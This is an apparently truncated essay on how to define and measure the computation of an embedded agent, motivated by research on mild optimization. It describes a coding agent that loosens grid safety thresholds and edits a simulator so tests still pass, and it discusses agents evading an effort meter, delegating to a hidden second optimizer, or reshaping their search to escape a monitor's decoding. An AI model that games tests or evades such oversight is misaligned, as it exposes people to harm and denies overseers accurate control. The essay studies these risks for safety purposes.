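# Defining and measuring the computation of an embedded agent

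## Why anyone wants to measure an agent's effort

An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on. It is made of the same stuff as its environment, and the same physical process computes both. People and robots are embedded agents, and so is a program that can access and alter the server it runs on. When such an agent works out what to do, its thinking is a physical event that uses time, electricity and hardware. Defining the agent's computation means deciding which events in the world belong to it, and measuring it means finding how much of it took place. Computer scientists, physicists and philosophers have all worked on parts of these problems. The interest in agents in particular came from AI safety, where some researchers would like AI systems to try less hard.

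### Trying less hard

Mild optimization means pursuing a goal well enough without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. In the *Mild optimization* entry of Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI system asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, but a system that optimizes hard may never stop, because some further step can always raise the probability that at least one car is pink, say from 0.999 to 0.9999. It could end up filling galaxies with pink cars.

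*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that writing a better goal won't avoid this, because a safe goal for a very capable system takes more information than anyone could supply. It describes a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass, which leaves the grid open to a catastrophic blackout. An engineer can patch that loophole after seeing it, but to rule out all such loopholes in advance, the designer would have to convey something like millions or billions of terabytes about what people want, by the paper's rough figures for a coding agent. The proof makes the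 strong assumption that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other or, in a second version, about the value of any outcome outside the same known cluster. People do generalize about what they want, so the true requirement could be much smaller.

In the same model, a clumsy agent is safe because wrecking the grid takes competence. Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can convey, some goal expressible in those bits, pursued with some intermediate degree of optimization pressure, does better than acting without information. The proof requires only a mild condition, that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. The theorem does not show how to find the right degree of pressure. Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic about finding it. Under Goodhart's law, a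 measure stops being a good guide once someone optimizes for it, and they argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the point where this happens beforehand. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization.

Effort is the obvious quantity to measure when limiting an agent. Here it means the resources an agent spends on working out what to do, whichever resource one decides to count. Extreme plans are presumably rare and take a lot of searching to find, so a system that spends only modest effort on a task might never find one. A designer can limit effort by capping it or by subtracting a measured amount of it from the agent's score.

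*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) listed mild optimization among eight research problems. It described rough versions already in use. Engineers stop training a model early to keep it from fitting its data too closely, and game designers limit how many moves ahead a chess program searches so that human opponents can enjoy the game. But the paper could not offer a general penalty for optimizing too hard, "because it is not yet clear how to measure optimization".

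Ten years later, developers do penalize effort, but to balance cost against quality. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that DeepSeek trained by subtracting a penalty from the reward that grows with the number of reasoning tokens (short chunks of text). The penalty rate is highest at the lowest effort setting and falls exponentially as the setting rises. This lets users ask for less thinking without imposing a hard limit.

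Less thinking may not make an agent's behaviour milder. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers told GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, to fix bugs that did not exist, so the right response was to leave the code alone. Across four levels of thinking effort, the model did this in 61.5% of cases at the lowest level and 65.8% at the highest, a difference well within the margin of error of about seven points. Changing the wording of the instructions had a larger effect. The evidence is limited, because the experiment tested only one model and an unneeded edit is much less serious than an extreme plan.

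The link is also open to doubt in principle, because an extreme plan can take little computation to find. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physics allows, which would meet the target with hardly any thought. In a more worrying case from Arbital, a capable but lazy system builds a second AI to do the hard optimizing, so its own effort stays small. Yudkowsky therefore wants the measurement to include the power of any such second optimizer, even one that arises inside the system as a side effect. A system could still pass if the helper it built were as mild as itself.

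Some proposals limit a different quantity. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor devised, picks at random from, say, the top 1% of its possible actions, and so restricts how finely the agent selects and leaves open how long it thinks. Its weak point is the starting list: someone has to supply a distribution over actions from which a random draw is safe and a draw from the top 1% is useful. The optimization pressure in Goldilocks' Law is likewise a matter of behaviour. It is the weight λ in

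λ × (expected reward under the imperfect goal) − (divergence from the uninformed baseline),

where the divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Two agents can depart equally far from a baseline after very different amounts of thinking.

This is still a small line of work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a yearly survey by Arb Research, lists four outputs under mild optimization and 44 under sparse coding, which is just one family of techniques for interpreting neural networks.

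### An agent inside its own environment

Much of the theory of rational choice has no way to account for the effort of thinking. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain why with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses the buttons, and can hold the whole game in his head. He never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't part of the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is too small to store a complete model of that world, and her own decision is one of the facts about it.

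The standard formal version of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which weighs every computable environment it could be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so no machine inside any of those environments could run it. Since its deliberation happens nowhere in the world it acts on, there is no computation in that world to measure, and a score defined over the world's states cannot depend on the agent's thinking.

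Emmy, by contrast, is an embedded agent. Demski and Garrabrant list four properties of such an agent: it lacks well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and it is made of parts similar to those of everything else. Because Emmy is made of such parts, her thinking has physical effects that an instrument can measure, such as current through a chip or minutes on a clock. A score that depends on the state of the world can therefore also depend on her thinking.

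The other properties also cause problems for this scheme. If no fixed channel separates Emmy from her surroundings, someone has to decide where she ends before they can read the meter. An agent that can alter its surroundings can also alter the meter, or do its thinking somewhere the meter doesn't measure.

### A charge on thinking in a simple model

A simple stopping problem shows what a penalty on effort would do if it worked perfectly. Suppose an agent draws candidate plans at random, each with a value equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each draw lowers the agent's payoff by c. The agent can stop at any time and carry out the best plan it has found, whose value is b.

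One more draw helps only if it beats b. That happens with probability 1 − b, and the average improvement is then (1 − b)/2, so the expected gain from drawing again is (1 − b)²/2. The draw is worth its price as long as this exceeds c. The agent should therefore stop once

b > 1 − √(2c).

Looking one draw ahead is enough because b never falls, so if the next draw is not worth taking, no later draw will be.

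When c, the value lost per draw, is 0.02, the agent stops at the first plan worth more than 0.8, which takes five draws on average. At c = 0.005, it stops at the first plan worth more than 0.9, which takes ten draws on average. If c is 0.5 or more, even the first draw isn't worth making. If c is 0, the agent keeps drawing forever in search of a plan worth 1.

The economist Herbert Simon called taking the first option that meets a threshold satisficing. This agent's threshold follows from maximizing its total score, including the penalty for thinking, rather than being set by a designer. That may be an advantage. Arbital points out that an ordinary satisficer has no reason to avoid turning itself into a maximizer, since a maximizer also meets the threshold. An agent penalized for all its thinking does have a reason, as long as the penalty applies wherever the thinking happens.

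How much limiting effort improves safety depends on where the bad plans are on the scale. Suppose every plan in the top millionth gets its score by exploiting a flaw in the goal. With no charge for searching, the agent is bound to end up with one of these plans. With a bar at 0.8, it is equally likely to settle on any value between 0.8 and 1, so the chance of an exploit is 0.000001 divided by 0.2, or five in a million. But if half of all the plans above 0.8 are exploits, the chance is one half. A heavier charge lowers it, to a quarter at c = 0.08, where the bar is 0.6. The chance cannot fall below one in ten while the agent searches at all, and it gets near that only when the charge is so heavy that the agent accepts almost any plan it draws first. The case for limiting effort therefore depends on exploits being confined roughly to the very top of the scale, and the paperclip example shows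 that they may not be.

The model also assumes perfect measurement of the agent's search. Suppose the meter catches only one draw in a hundred, so that the average penalty per draw is 0.0002 instead of the 0.02 the designer intended. The bar rises from 0.8 to 0.98, the average search grows from five draws to fifty, and the chance of an exploit in the first picture rises tenfold. Real meters will also usually count the computation that carries out a plan along with the computation that chose it. A penalty on the total favours plans that are simple to execute, whether or not they are mild.

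Even a faulty measure of effort might help. An agent penalized for computation takes one of the first acceptable plans it finds, so if most acceptable plans don't interfere with the measure, the agent is less likely to find one that evades it. But this protection weakens over repeated decisions. If the agent has a 1% chance of escaping the penalty at each decision, the chance that the penalty still applies is about 37% after 100 decisions and below 1% after 500. Once the agent escapes, it has no reason for restraint in any later decision.

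### Three agents plan a delivery round

A routing problem helps in comparing measures. An agent has to find the shortest route for a van that leaves a depot, visits ten stops once each and comes back. The agent knows the distance from each place to every other, which may differ by direction because of one-way streets. Only one route is the shortest.

The brute-force agent tries every order of the ten stops, and there are 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders. Each round has eleven legs, so computing its length takes ten additions, or 36,288,000 for all the orders. Keeping track of the shortest takes another 3,628,799 comparisons, for a total of about 39.9 million operations. Bellmore and Nemhauser (1968) note in *The Traveling Salesman Problem* that half the orders would be enough if every distance were the same in both directions, because each round would have the same length backwards.

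The dynamic-programming agent uses a method that Richard Bellman published in 1962, and Michael Held and Richard Karp independently in the same year. It solves small pieces of the problem once, writes the answers in a table and builds larger answers out of them:

1. For each stop, write down the distance from the depot.
2. For each pair of stops, and each choice of which comes last, write down the length of the path from the depot through the pair.
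3. Do the same for sets of three, four and so on up to ten. To find the shortest path through a set that ends at stop j, try each other member i as the last but one, look up the shortest path through the rest of the set that ends at i, and add the leg from i to j. Keep the smallest result.
4. When the set contains all ten stops, add the leg home from each possible last stop and take the smallest total.

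Step 3 is the core of it. In the notation of Weisstein, in *Held-Karp Algorithm*, with D(S, j) for the shortest path that starts at the depot, covers the set S and ends at j,

D(S, j) = the minimum, over i in S other than j, of D(S without j, i) + (distance from i to j).

*Exact TSP algorithm* (Eppstein, 2024) works through a case with three stops, p, q and r, at distances 18, 21 and 17 from the depot. The distance from p to q is 14, from p to r 15, and from q to r 29. To find the shortest path from the depot through all three stops that ends at q, the agent compares two routes. Visiting r, then p, then q takes 32 + 14 = 46, and visiting p, then r, then q takes 33 + 29 = 62. The agent records 46 and does not consider the longer path again. The shortest paths ending at p and r are 60 and 50. Adding the return to the depot gives a total of 78 for the path ending at p and 67 for each of the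 other two, which are the same round trip in opposite directions.

With three stops, the table saves little, since dynamic programming takes 20 operations and brute force takes 23. With ten stops, the table has 5,120 entries, and filling it in and finishing the calculation takes 40,989 operations (23,050 additions and 17,939 comparisons). The gap between the two methods keeps widening as the number of stops grows. *The Travelling Salesperson Problem*, a textbook section, estimates that at a million steps a second, a problem of size 20 takes less than seven minutes by dynamic programming and more than 77,000 years by brute force. However, dynamic programming needs memory to store the table.

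The lookup agent has the answer on file, because somebody solved this round before. It reads out the route.

| Agent | Additions | Comparisons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 36,288,000 | 3,628,799 | 39,916,799 |
| Dynamic programming | 23,050 | 17,939 | 40,989 |
| Lookup | 0 | 0 | 0, plus one lookup |

All three agents send the van along the same route.

### Four tests for a measure

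Any proposed measure of effort faces four tests, and the delivery round gives each of them something to bite on.

Attribution is the problem of determining whose computation it is. The lookup agent did almost no computation today, but somebody once had to search for the stored route, and a measurement that starts today will miss that search.

A measure is invariant if its number stays the same when the machine or the description changes. An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a machine or person can follow without using judgement. Brute force and dynamic programming are two algorithms for the same problem, and their counts differ by a factor of about 970. Even for a single algorithm, the count depends on what the machine can do in one step. On hardware that adds up a whole round in one step, the brute-force total drops from 39.9 million to about 7.3 million. Theorists often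 avoid this dependence by agreeing on an idealized computer, usually a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. A suitable Turing machine can compute anything that an ordinary computer can, though the number of steps may be very different.

The third test, validity, is whether the measure tracks how hard the agent optimizes. How narrowly an agent selects an outcome can be measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Selecting one option from a set takes as many bits as the base-2 logarithm of the number of options, which is how many times that number must be halved to reach 1. Selecting one of 8 options therefore takes 3 bits, and selecting the best of 3,628,800 possible orders takes about 21.8 bits, whichever agent does it.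 The number of operations used to make that same selection ranges from 39.9 million down to a single lookup.

For mild optimization, the most important test is how an agent would respond to a penalty on computation. If we penalize the brute-force agent for every addition and comparison, its best response is to switch to dynamic programming or, better still, to find out whether someone already has the answer. Its penalty then falls almost to zero, but the van still takes the shortest of the 3,628,800 routes.

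## When a physical process counts as a computation

Counting an agent's steps requires a rule for what a step is. The voltages in the chip that plans the delivery round rise and fall, but nothing marks any of these changes as an addition. Philosophers call the relation between a physical process and the abstract computation it carries out "implementation". The number of steps a process took is well defined only if there is a fact about which computation it implements.

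### A rock that computes 0101

In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam proposed what is now called the simple mapping account. On this account, a physical system performs a computation if its physical states can be paired with the computation's states so that their transitions match. Whenever the computation would go from state A to state B, the system goes from a physical state paired with A to one paired with B.

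A calculator meets this condition, but so does almost everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock in the morning sun, whose temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we pair T and T+2 with 0, and T+1 and T+3 with 1, the rock goes through 0, 1, 0, 1, so it implements a NOT gate wired back to its own input, which flips at every step.

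Putnam turned this into a general argument in 1988, which *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (Sprevak 2012) sets out. If an object can be affected by its surroundings, as a rock can, small influences such as gravity keep its microscopic state from ever repeating exactly. We can divide a period of time into four intervals and call the rock's condition in each r1, r2, r3 and r4. If we count r1 and r3 as state A, and r2 and r4 as state B, the rock has gone through A, B, A, B. Other groupings give other sequences. Putnam concluded that every such object implements every finite automaton without inputs. A finite automaton is a device with a limited number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. Grouping different conditions into one state is legitimate in itself, since a single state of an ordinary PC also covers many different electrical conditions. John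 Searle made the point less formally, arguing that a brick wall contains so many moving atoms that some pattern among them almost certainly matches a running word processor.

The theorem is especially bad for measurement because, in Putnam's wording, quoted in *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013), it covers any number of steps in any interval of time. The number of steps the rock takes in a morning depends only on how many intervals we divide the morning into, whether four or a billion. In the same way, someone could describe the lookup agent's chip as trying all 3,628,800 orders while it fetches the stored route.

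Jack Copeland objects that Putnam chooses the computation first and then divides up the rock's states to fit it. In a genuine description, Copeland argues, the mapping is chosen first and stays fixed while the system runs. This is a sensible rule for measuring computation, but it doesn't determine which mapping to fix.

### What the rock would have done otherwise

A device is an adding machine only if it would also have given the right answer to sums that nobody entered. The counterfactual account generalizes this by requiring the pairing to hold for what a system would have done as well as for what it did. The rock fails because, had it been at temperature T in the evening, it would not have warmed to T+1.

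David Chalmers at first thought this requirement was enough to block Putnam's argument, but later showed that it wasn't. Suppose an object contains a clock, which moves reliably through positions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, we can pair the successive clock positions with the successive states of any automaton without inputs. If that run misses some of the automaton's states, we can pair the clock positions with the dial at 2 with a run that starts from a missing state, and repeat this with new dial settings until every state is paired. All the transitions then hold counterfactually, because the clock would have advanced at any dial setting. A rock with a wristwatch inside it therefore meets the requirement for every automaton without inputs.

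Requiring real inputs and outputs, such as keystrokes in and text out, rules out the brick wall. But Chalmers found that a system with a dial and a part that records its inputs still implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. The requirement is little help in measuring effort, because all three delivery agents can take in the same distances and return the same route, so comparing inputs and outputs doesn't distinguish 39.9 million operations from one lookup.

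Causal accounts require each physical state to cause the next. The rock fails again, because the sun's heat causes it to reach T+1, rather than its being at T. Dispositional accounts, which Colin Klein has defended, require the system itself to have a tendency to make the transition, and the rock has no such tendency.

Chalmers also treats the state of a computation as a list of sub-states and requires each sub-state to have its own component in the physical system. For the dynamic-programming agent, each entry in the table must have its own memory cells, and the cells must affect one another as the algorithm prescribes. This condition seems much harder for a rock to meet, but Sprevak argues that a rock can still meet it. Chalmers takes separate components to mean separate regions of space, and a rock has plenty of neighbouring regions, each of which Putnam's construction works on. The condition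 also rules out some working computers, because signals at different frequencies can carry different sub-states through the same space.

Causal accounts may exclude too much in another way. Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems*, works through a small Turing machine by hand, sketching the tape after every step. No sketch causes the next one, so a causal account may exclude this case, even though Turing began from a person calculating on paper. One could reply that the person and the paper together are the computer. Schweizer answers that whatever happens in the person's brain need not resemble the structure of the Turing machine at all.

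Even if these accounts succeed against Putnam, they still imply that everything computes something, as *Review of Physical Computation*, a review of an earlier book by Gualtiero Piccinini, points out. The rock has some causal structure, and so do the delivery van's tyres. We need a further reason to exclude the tyres from what a meter measures.

### Meaning, function and simplicity

One possible reason comes from the semantic account, on which only states that represent something can be computational. The chip's memory cells represent distances between stops, but the rock's temperatures represent nothing, so this account excludes the rock. One objection is that the mathematical theory of computation works without specifying what any symbol represents. Another is that if anything can represent anything as long as someone interprets it that way, the rock's temperatures can also represent distances,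 and the account no longer excludes the rock.

On Piccinini's mechanistic account, a computer is a mechanism whose parts have the function of handling states according to a rule that can be carried out in different materials. The rock doesn't compute because its parts have no such function. This account also explains how a computer can make mistakes. If a faulty chip gives the wrong sum, a causal account implies that it correctly computed something else, whereas the mechanistic account implies that it failed to add. But the mechanistic account requires functions to be objective, because if an observer could decide what a part's function is, the observer could also decide what counts as a computer.

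Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, proposes ranking rival mappings by their description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces the mapping on a fixed reference machine. The mapping must also respect counterfactuals. A chip's mapping is short because one rule, that a high voltage is 1 and a low voltage is 0, covers millions of components over billions of cycles. Putnam's mapping is long because it needs a separate entry for each slice of the rock's history. The 0101 mapping is as short as the chip's, however, so the counterfactual condition has to exclude it. The ranking also provides no cutoff for how complicated a mapping can be before it stops counting, and no general procedure can compute description lengths.

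### Mappings that do the work themselves

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson objects by imagining someone who wants to use a waterfall to play chess. They must encode the board position as a starting state of the water, let the water fall, and decode its final state into a good move. Aaronson conjectures that any program that plays this way could be replaced by one that plays equally well, needs similar time and memory, and doesn't use the waterfall. If he is right, the encoding and decoding do all the computation needed to choose the move.

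Complexity theorists face the same difficulty when they try to identify the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. They do this by translating one problem into another. But if the translation can itself take polynomial time, it can solve the first problem without using the second, so every problem counts as hardest. The usual remedy is to limit the translation to very little memory. Aaronson concludes that two computations are equivalent in an interesting sense only if the translation between them is too weak to solve either one.

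This is useful for measuring effort because we can count the work in a translation too. If reading the shortest route off the waterfall takes 40,989 additions and comparisons, those operations belong in the total. The theory is less help with a single round of ten stops, since it deals with how work grows as problems get bigger. We also can't learn anything interesting from it about the rock, because flipping between 0 and 1 is so easy that any translator could do it without the rock.

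### The same information, no more and no less

The most demanding of the mapping accounts comes from Neal Anderson and Piccinini's book *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024). Their robust mapping account has three conditions:

- Every value of every variable in the computation has physical states that map onto it. The rock meets this condition, with two temperatures for 0 and two for 1.
- The physical transitions match the computational ones. The rock meets this too, at least while the sun is warming it.
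- Each physical state carries exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state it maps onto. This is where the rock fails. Knowing that the device is in state 0 tells us only that a 1 comes next. Knowing that the rock is at T+2 tells us that this is the second 0 and that the second 1 comes next.

In *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, Anderson and Piccinini call the last condition the central one because it rules out arbitrary groupings of physical states. In a real flip-flop circuit, a low voltage in the third cycle is the same as a low voltage in the first. According to Kersten's 2026 review, *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, they also use the condition against a Chalmers-style automaton construction.

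The account still leaves some choice about which physical properties to consider. A real chip heats up as it runs, so its complete physical state also reflects how long it has been running. The chip meets the account's criterion only if we consider the voltages and ignore the heat. Anderson and Piccinini allow for this in an exchange with Marcin Miłkowski on The Brains Blog, explaining that a physical property can be irrelevant to one computation and relevant to another in the same system. They also describe a stricter grade of implementation, in which an agent must be able to use the system on inputs it chooses, without the equipment that encodes the inputs or reads the outputs doing any of the computation. Aaronson's waterfall would not meet this stricter standard. Danielle Williams, also on The Brains Blog, criticizes the book for largely dropping the account in favor of the mechanistic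 account when it moves from artifacts to biology.

### Decodings known in advance

Much of this dispute hardly matters for a manufactured chip, because an engineer chose the mapping before the chip existed. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (Wolpert and Korbel, 2025) calls such systems constructed computers. For a non-constructed computer, such as a brain, a cell or an ant colony, a scientist has to infer the decoding or impose one.

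Their formal definition covers both. Let f be the rule by which a physical system changes over time, and g the rule by which a computation changes. An encoding φ assigns to each state y of the computation a set φ(y) of physical states, and these sets do not overlap. The system emulates the computation if, for every y and every pair of times t and t′ with t′ later,

f(t, t′, φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(t, t′, y)).

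If the system starts in any physical state that stands for y and evolves according to physics from t to t′, it must end up in a state that stands for whatever the computation would have reached from y by t′. This must hold for every y, so the definition also covers states that never come up in a particular run.

Wolpert and Korbel's definition still counts the rock as computing. If the sun warms it by one degree per step, even temperatures can represent 0 and odd ones 1, so each step flips the bit. Wolpert and Korbel intend the definition to be broad because they want to find all the computations that a given system emulates. They then discuss ways to narrow the set, such as requiring encoding and decoding to run in polynomial time, which limits how much of the computation can happen in those steps. Without some such limit, the encoding could work out the answer and put the system directly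 into a state that represents it, and the system would only have to remain in that state.

Wolpert and Korbel also prove that one system can emulate infinitely many computations. Their proof starts from a universal Turing machine, which takes a program p and data x and returns whatever p would return on x. Suppose a physical system has starting states that stand for pairs (p, x) and later states that stand for the results. If we consider only the starting states in which p is the brute-force route finder, the system always goes from a set of distances to the route finder's answer, so on this reading it is a route finder. The same is true for every other program. This form of the proof matches only inputs and outputs, but Wolpert and Korbel say that with more work it extends to their full definition.

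This result is much weaker than Putnam's. Each program has its own starting states, as on a laptop, so the result doesn't imply that a single run of the route finder is also a run of a chess program. A single run can still have two correct descriptions. If the machine interprets the route finder line by line, it is running both the interpreter and the route finder, and the interpreter usually takes many more steps.

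### One chip, several counts

Sprevak notes that the same PC can implement a finite automaton, a Turing machine, a register machine and Microsoft Word at once. Each description has its own steps, and even within one description there may be a choice about what counts as a step. Chalmers asks whether a Turing machine that writes a symbol and then moves its head has made one transition or two, and adds that little depends on the answer. That is right for his question, but the choice could double a count of the machine's steps.

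The delivery round shows how much the counts can differ. Suppose we count each addition or comparison as one instruction, ignore instructions that only move data, and assume that each counted instruction passes 32-bit numbers through a simple circuit of 160 gates. A search step is one complete order tried for brute force, and one table entry filled for dynamic programming.

| Agent | Search steps | Instructions | Gate operations |
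|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 3,628,800 | 39,916,799 | about 6.4 billion |
| Dynamic programming | 5,120 | 40,989 | about 6.6 million |

Brute force does more computation by every measure, but how much more depends on the measure. It takes about 709 times as many search steps and 974 times as many instructions. The search-step ratio is less reliable because it counts a table entry and a complete order each as one step, although they are different things.

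None of these counts is uniquely correct. On the robust mapping account, a system really runs several computations at once when one is embedded in another and each satisfies the information condition. Schweizer goes further and holds that computation is a matter of convention, with no deeper fact about what a system computes. *Computation in Context* (2024) holds that a system computes relative to a labelling scheme, but that what it computes is far from trivial once the scheme is fixed. This position suits measurement better, because a designer can announce the unit before penalizing effort and apply it to every agent. The choice of unit affects the incentive, since an agent penalized for each instruction benefits from using instructions that each do more.

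Wolpert and Korbel suggest several ways to measure the amount of computation without identifying the computation. In one, an observer records a system's behaviour as a string of symbols and estimates how fast the string's description length grows as the record gets longer. In practice, the observer would use a compression program to get an upper bound. This rate can underestimate or overestimate an agent's effort. A short program can generate the brute-force agent's list of orders, so the list compresses to almost nothing however long the agent works. A record of coin flips gets the highest rate because it doesn't compress.

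### Doubling every wire

Suppose we agree to count gates, and someone doubles every gate and wire in a chip. Whether the chip then computes once or twice depends on how the copies connect. *Quantity of experience* (Bostrom, 2006) considers this case in an argument about whether duplicating a brain duplicates its experiences.

Bostrom imagines splitting a computer made of thick copper wires into two. He first draws an imaginary plane lengthwise through each wire, which changes nothing. He then puts a thin insulator along that plane, does the same for the gates and memory, and finally moves the two halves apart. He argues that one computer becomes two when the insulation goes in. Before that, a blockage in the upper half of a wire would have sent current through the lower half. Afterwards, each half could take different inputs and compute something different. The current need not change when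 the insulation is added, so a power meter could not detect that there were now two computers.

If each pair of doubled gates instead rejoins before the next pair, the two halves of the circuit cannot diverge, and cutting one branch would not change the result. Bostrom concludes that such a circuit duplicates single gate operations but not the larger computation. For the brute-force agent, the doubled circuit performs about 12.8 billion gate operations instead of 6.4 billion, while the number of instructions stays at 39.9 million.

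An insulator might let signals through at random with some probability, leaving the halves partly linked. Bostrom suggests that the number of experiences could then be a fraction, though he also considers the view that there is no definite number. His reasons for counting duplicates separately are largely ethical, such as the wrong of making a second copy of a brain in pain, and they don't carry over to effort. Two insulated halves that both run brute force on the same distances try 7,257,600 orders between them, but half are repeats and the choice of route is no more selective than before, which is a reason to count the search once. But insulated halves could also divide the orders between them or work on different rounds, so anyone using a meter that counts duplicates for less has to check that the halves are duplicates. Counting the hardware operations of both halves avoids this check,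 but it includes redundant work that makes the agent no better at finding extreme plans.

### Computation that nobody specified

The delivery agents so far escape the worst of these problems because their programmers wrote every step and know how to decode them. Other AI systems may not, even though people built them too. Suppose that engineers train a neural network on thousands of solved rounds until it can take in a table of distances and give out a good route. They know how each voltage in the chip stands for a number and can count the multiplications exactly, so at the level of arithmetic the network is a constructed computer. But nobody decided whether it should compare whole routes, build up partial paths, or recall similar rounds from training, so at the level of search it is much closer to a brain.

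Wolpert and Korbel acknowledge that their distinction is not sharp, giving the example of a turbulent flow altered to carry out a chosen computation. They also describe how neuroscientists often give an organism a task, assume that its brain performs the task optimally, and infer the algorithm from that. The engineers know which task they trained the network on, but they can't determine the number of search steps from the task alone, because brute force, dynamic programming and lookup all perform it.

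Engineers have a big advantage over neuroscientists: they can test counterfactuals directly, because they can read every number in the network, change any of them and run it again. If a number is supposed to be the length of a partial path, raising it should steer the network away from routes that begin with that path, just as it would in dynamic programming. Aaronson's objection to the waterfall also applies if the engineers train a second network to read partial paths out of the first. If the second network is powerful enough, and the distances are still recoverable from the numbers it reads, it may be computing the paths itself, so the engineers would need to keep it too weak to solve the routing problem alone.

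A penalty on arithmetic avoids this difficulty, because the hardware determines what counts as a multiplication regardless of what the network has learned. A penalty on search steps would depend on a decoding that the engineers inferred from the network when they studied it. If they then continued training with that penalty, the training would favour any change that put the search into a form their decoding would not detect.

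## Which computation belongs to the agent

Even after engineers define what counts as a multiplication, they must decide which multiplications belong to the agent. The server that plans the delivery round may also run the payroll and a second copy of the planner on the same chips. The agent boundary determines which parts of the world, and therefore which computations, belong to the agent. Alexei's screen and controller already mark this boundary, but someone has to draw it for Emmy.

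The same problem arises with ordinary objects. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) cites Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, in which the stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. The boundary is even harder to draw when an agent has copies. Demski and Garrabrant describe two robots with the same code and the same experiences. Where we draw the boundary around one of them determines whether it controls one action or two, and how much computation we attribute to it.

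### Agents that their world computes

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, built a formal theory of such agents in two steps. They first moved the agent's code and memory into the environment, which could then read and rewrite both, while an outside machine still ran the code. Then they removed the outside machine, so that the environment runs the code as well. The value of an agent with the history π₁ … πₜ₋₁ becomes

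V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = the sum, over every possible πₜ, of ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)].

Here πₜ is the agent's code and memory at step t, ρ is the probability that the environment produces πₜ from what came before, u is the utility of the history so far, and γₜ is the weight on that step. The best agent is the starting program π₁ with the highest value among those that fit within a fixed number of bits. The formula contains no actions or observations. It needs no time limit because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets.

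It also has no separate term for the agent's effort, because ρ includes the agent's thinking along with everything else in the world. A designer who wanted to penalize thinking would have to write the penalty into u, and would then have to specify which events in the world are thinking.

Orseau and Ring picture the agent as a square of cells in Conway's Game of Life, a grid on which each cell turns black or white by a fixed rule. The agent earns utility for as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. The designer chooses the first square, but Orseau and Ring leave open where the agent ends after that. The boundary "may quickly blur or disappear", since the heart can drift away from the original cells. πₜ may then be no more than whatever part of the world the utility function depends on, which can be the whole world.

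### A boundary for a patch of cells

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact condition for a computation to belong to an agent. Its environments are universal, meaning they can run any algorithm, and local, meaning the same rule applies everywhere and sets each cell's next value using only nearby cells. The Game of Life is one example. An agent is an automaton inside such an environment, with a set Θ of internal cells, a set X of input cells and a set Y of output cells. One function updates the internal cells and another sets the outputs.

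The condition is that, for some number of steps k,

bᵏ(Θ) = X,

where bᵏ(Θ) is the set of boundary cells whose present values, together with those of Θ, settle what Θ will contain k steps later. In the Game of Life, a square agent of 10 by 10 cells has a ring of 44 outside cells that can affect it within one step, and a band of 96 that can affect it within two. If those cells are exactly the agent's inputs, nothing can reach the inside by another route. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the rest of the world then behaves, from the agent's side, like the partly hidden environments of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards.

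They also prove that the agent's capacity can't exceed the size of its internal state space, so there are always input-output sequences it can't produce. An agent of 100 black-or-white cells has 2¹⁰⁰ possible internal states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If its inputs stop changing, it must return to an earlier state within that many updates and repeat itself from then on. The limit on capacity follows from the agent being a finite part of a larger world, so nobody has to impose it.

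The result sets an upper limit on what the agent can store and do, but measuring effort requires knowing how much the agent did in a given period. The limit also depends on what we include in Θ. If Θ leaves out a Turing machine's tape, the capacity of what remains is tiny, although the whole machine may be able to compute anything computable. Likewise, if an agent keeps its notes outside Θ, the capacity of Θ understates what the agent can do with them.

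We also can't identify the agent from this condition alone, because in a local world every finite patch of cells has a boundary of this kind, even a patch in which nothing happens. We have to propose Θ, X and Y before we can check whether they meet the condition.

### Letting statistics draw the line

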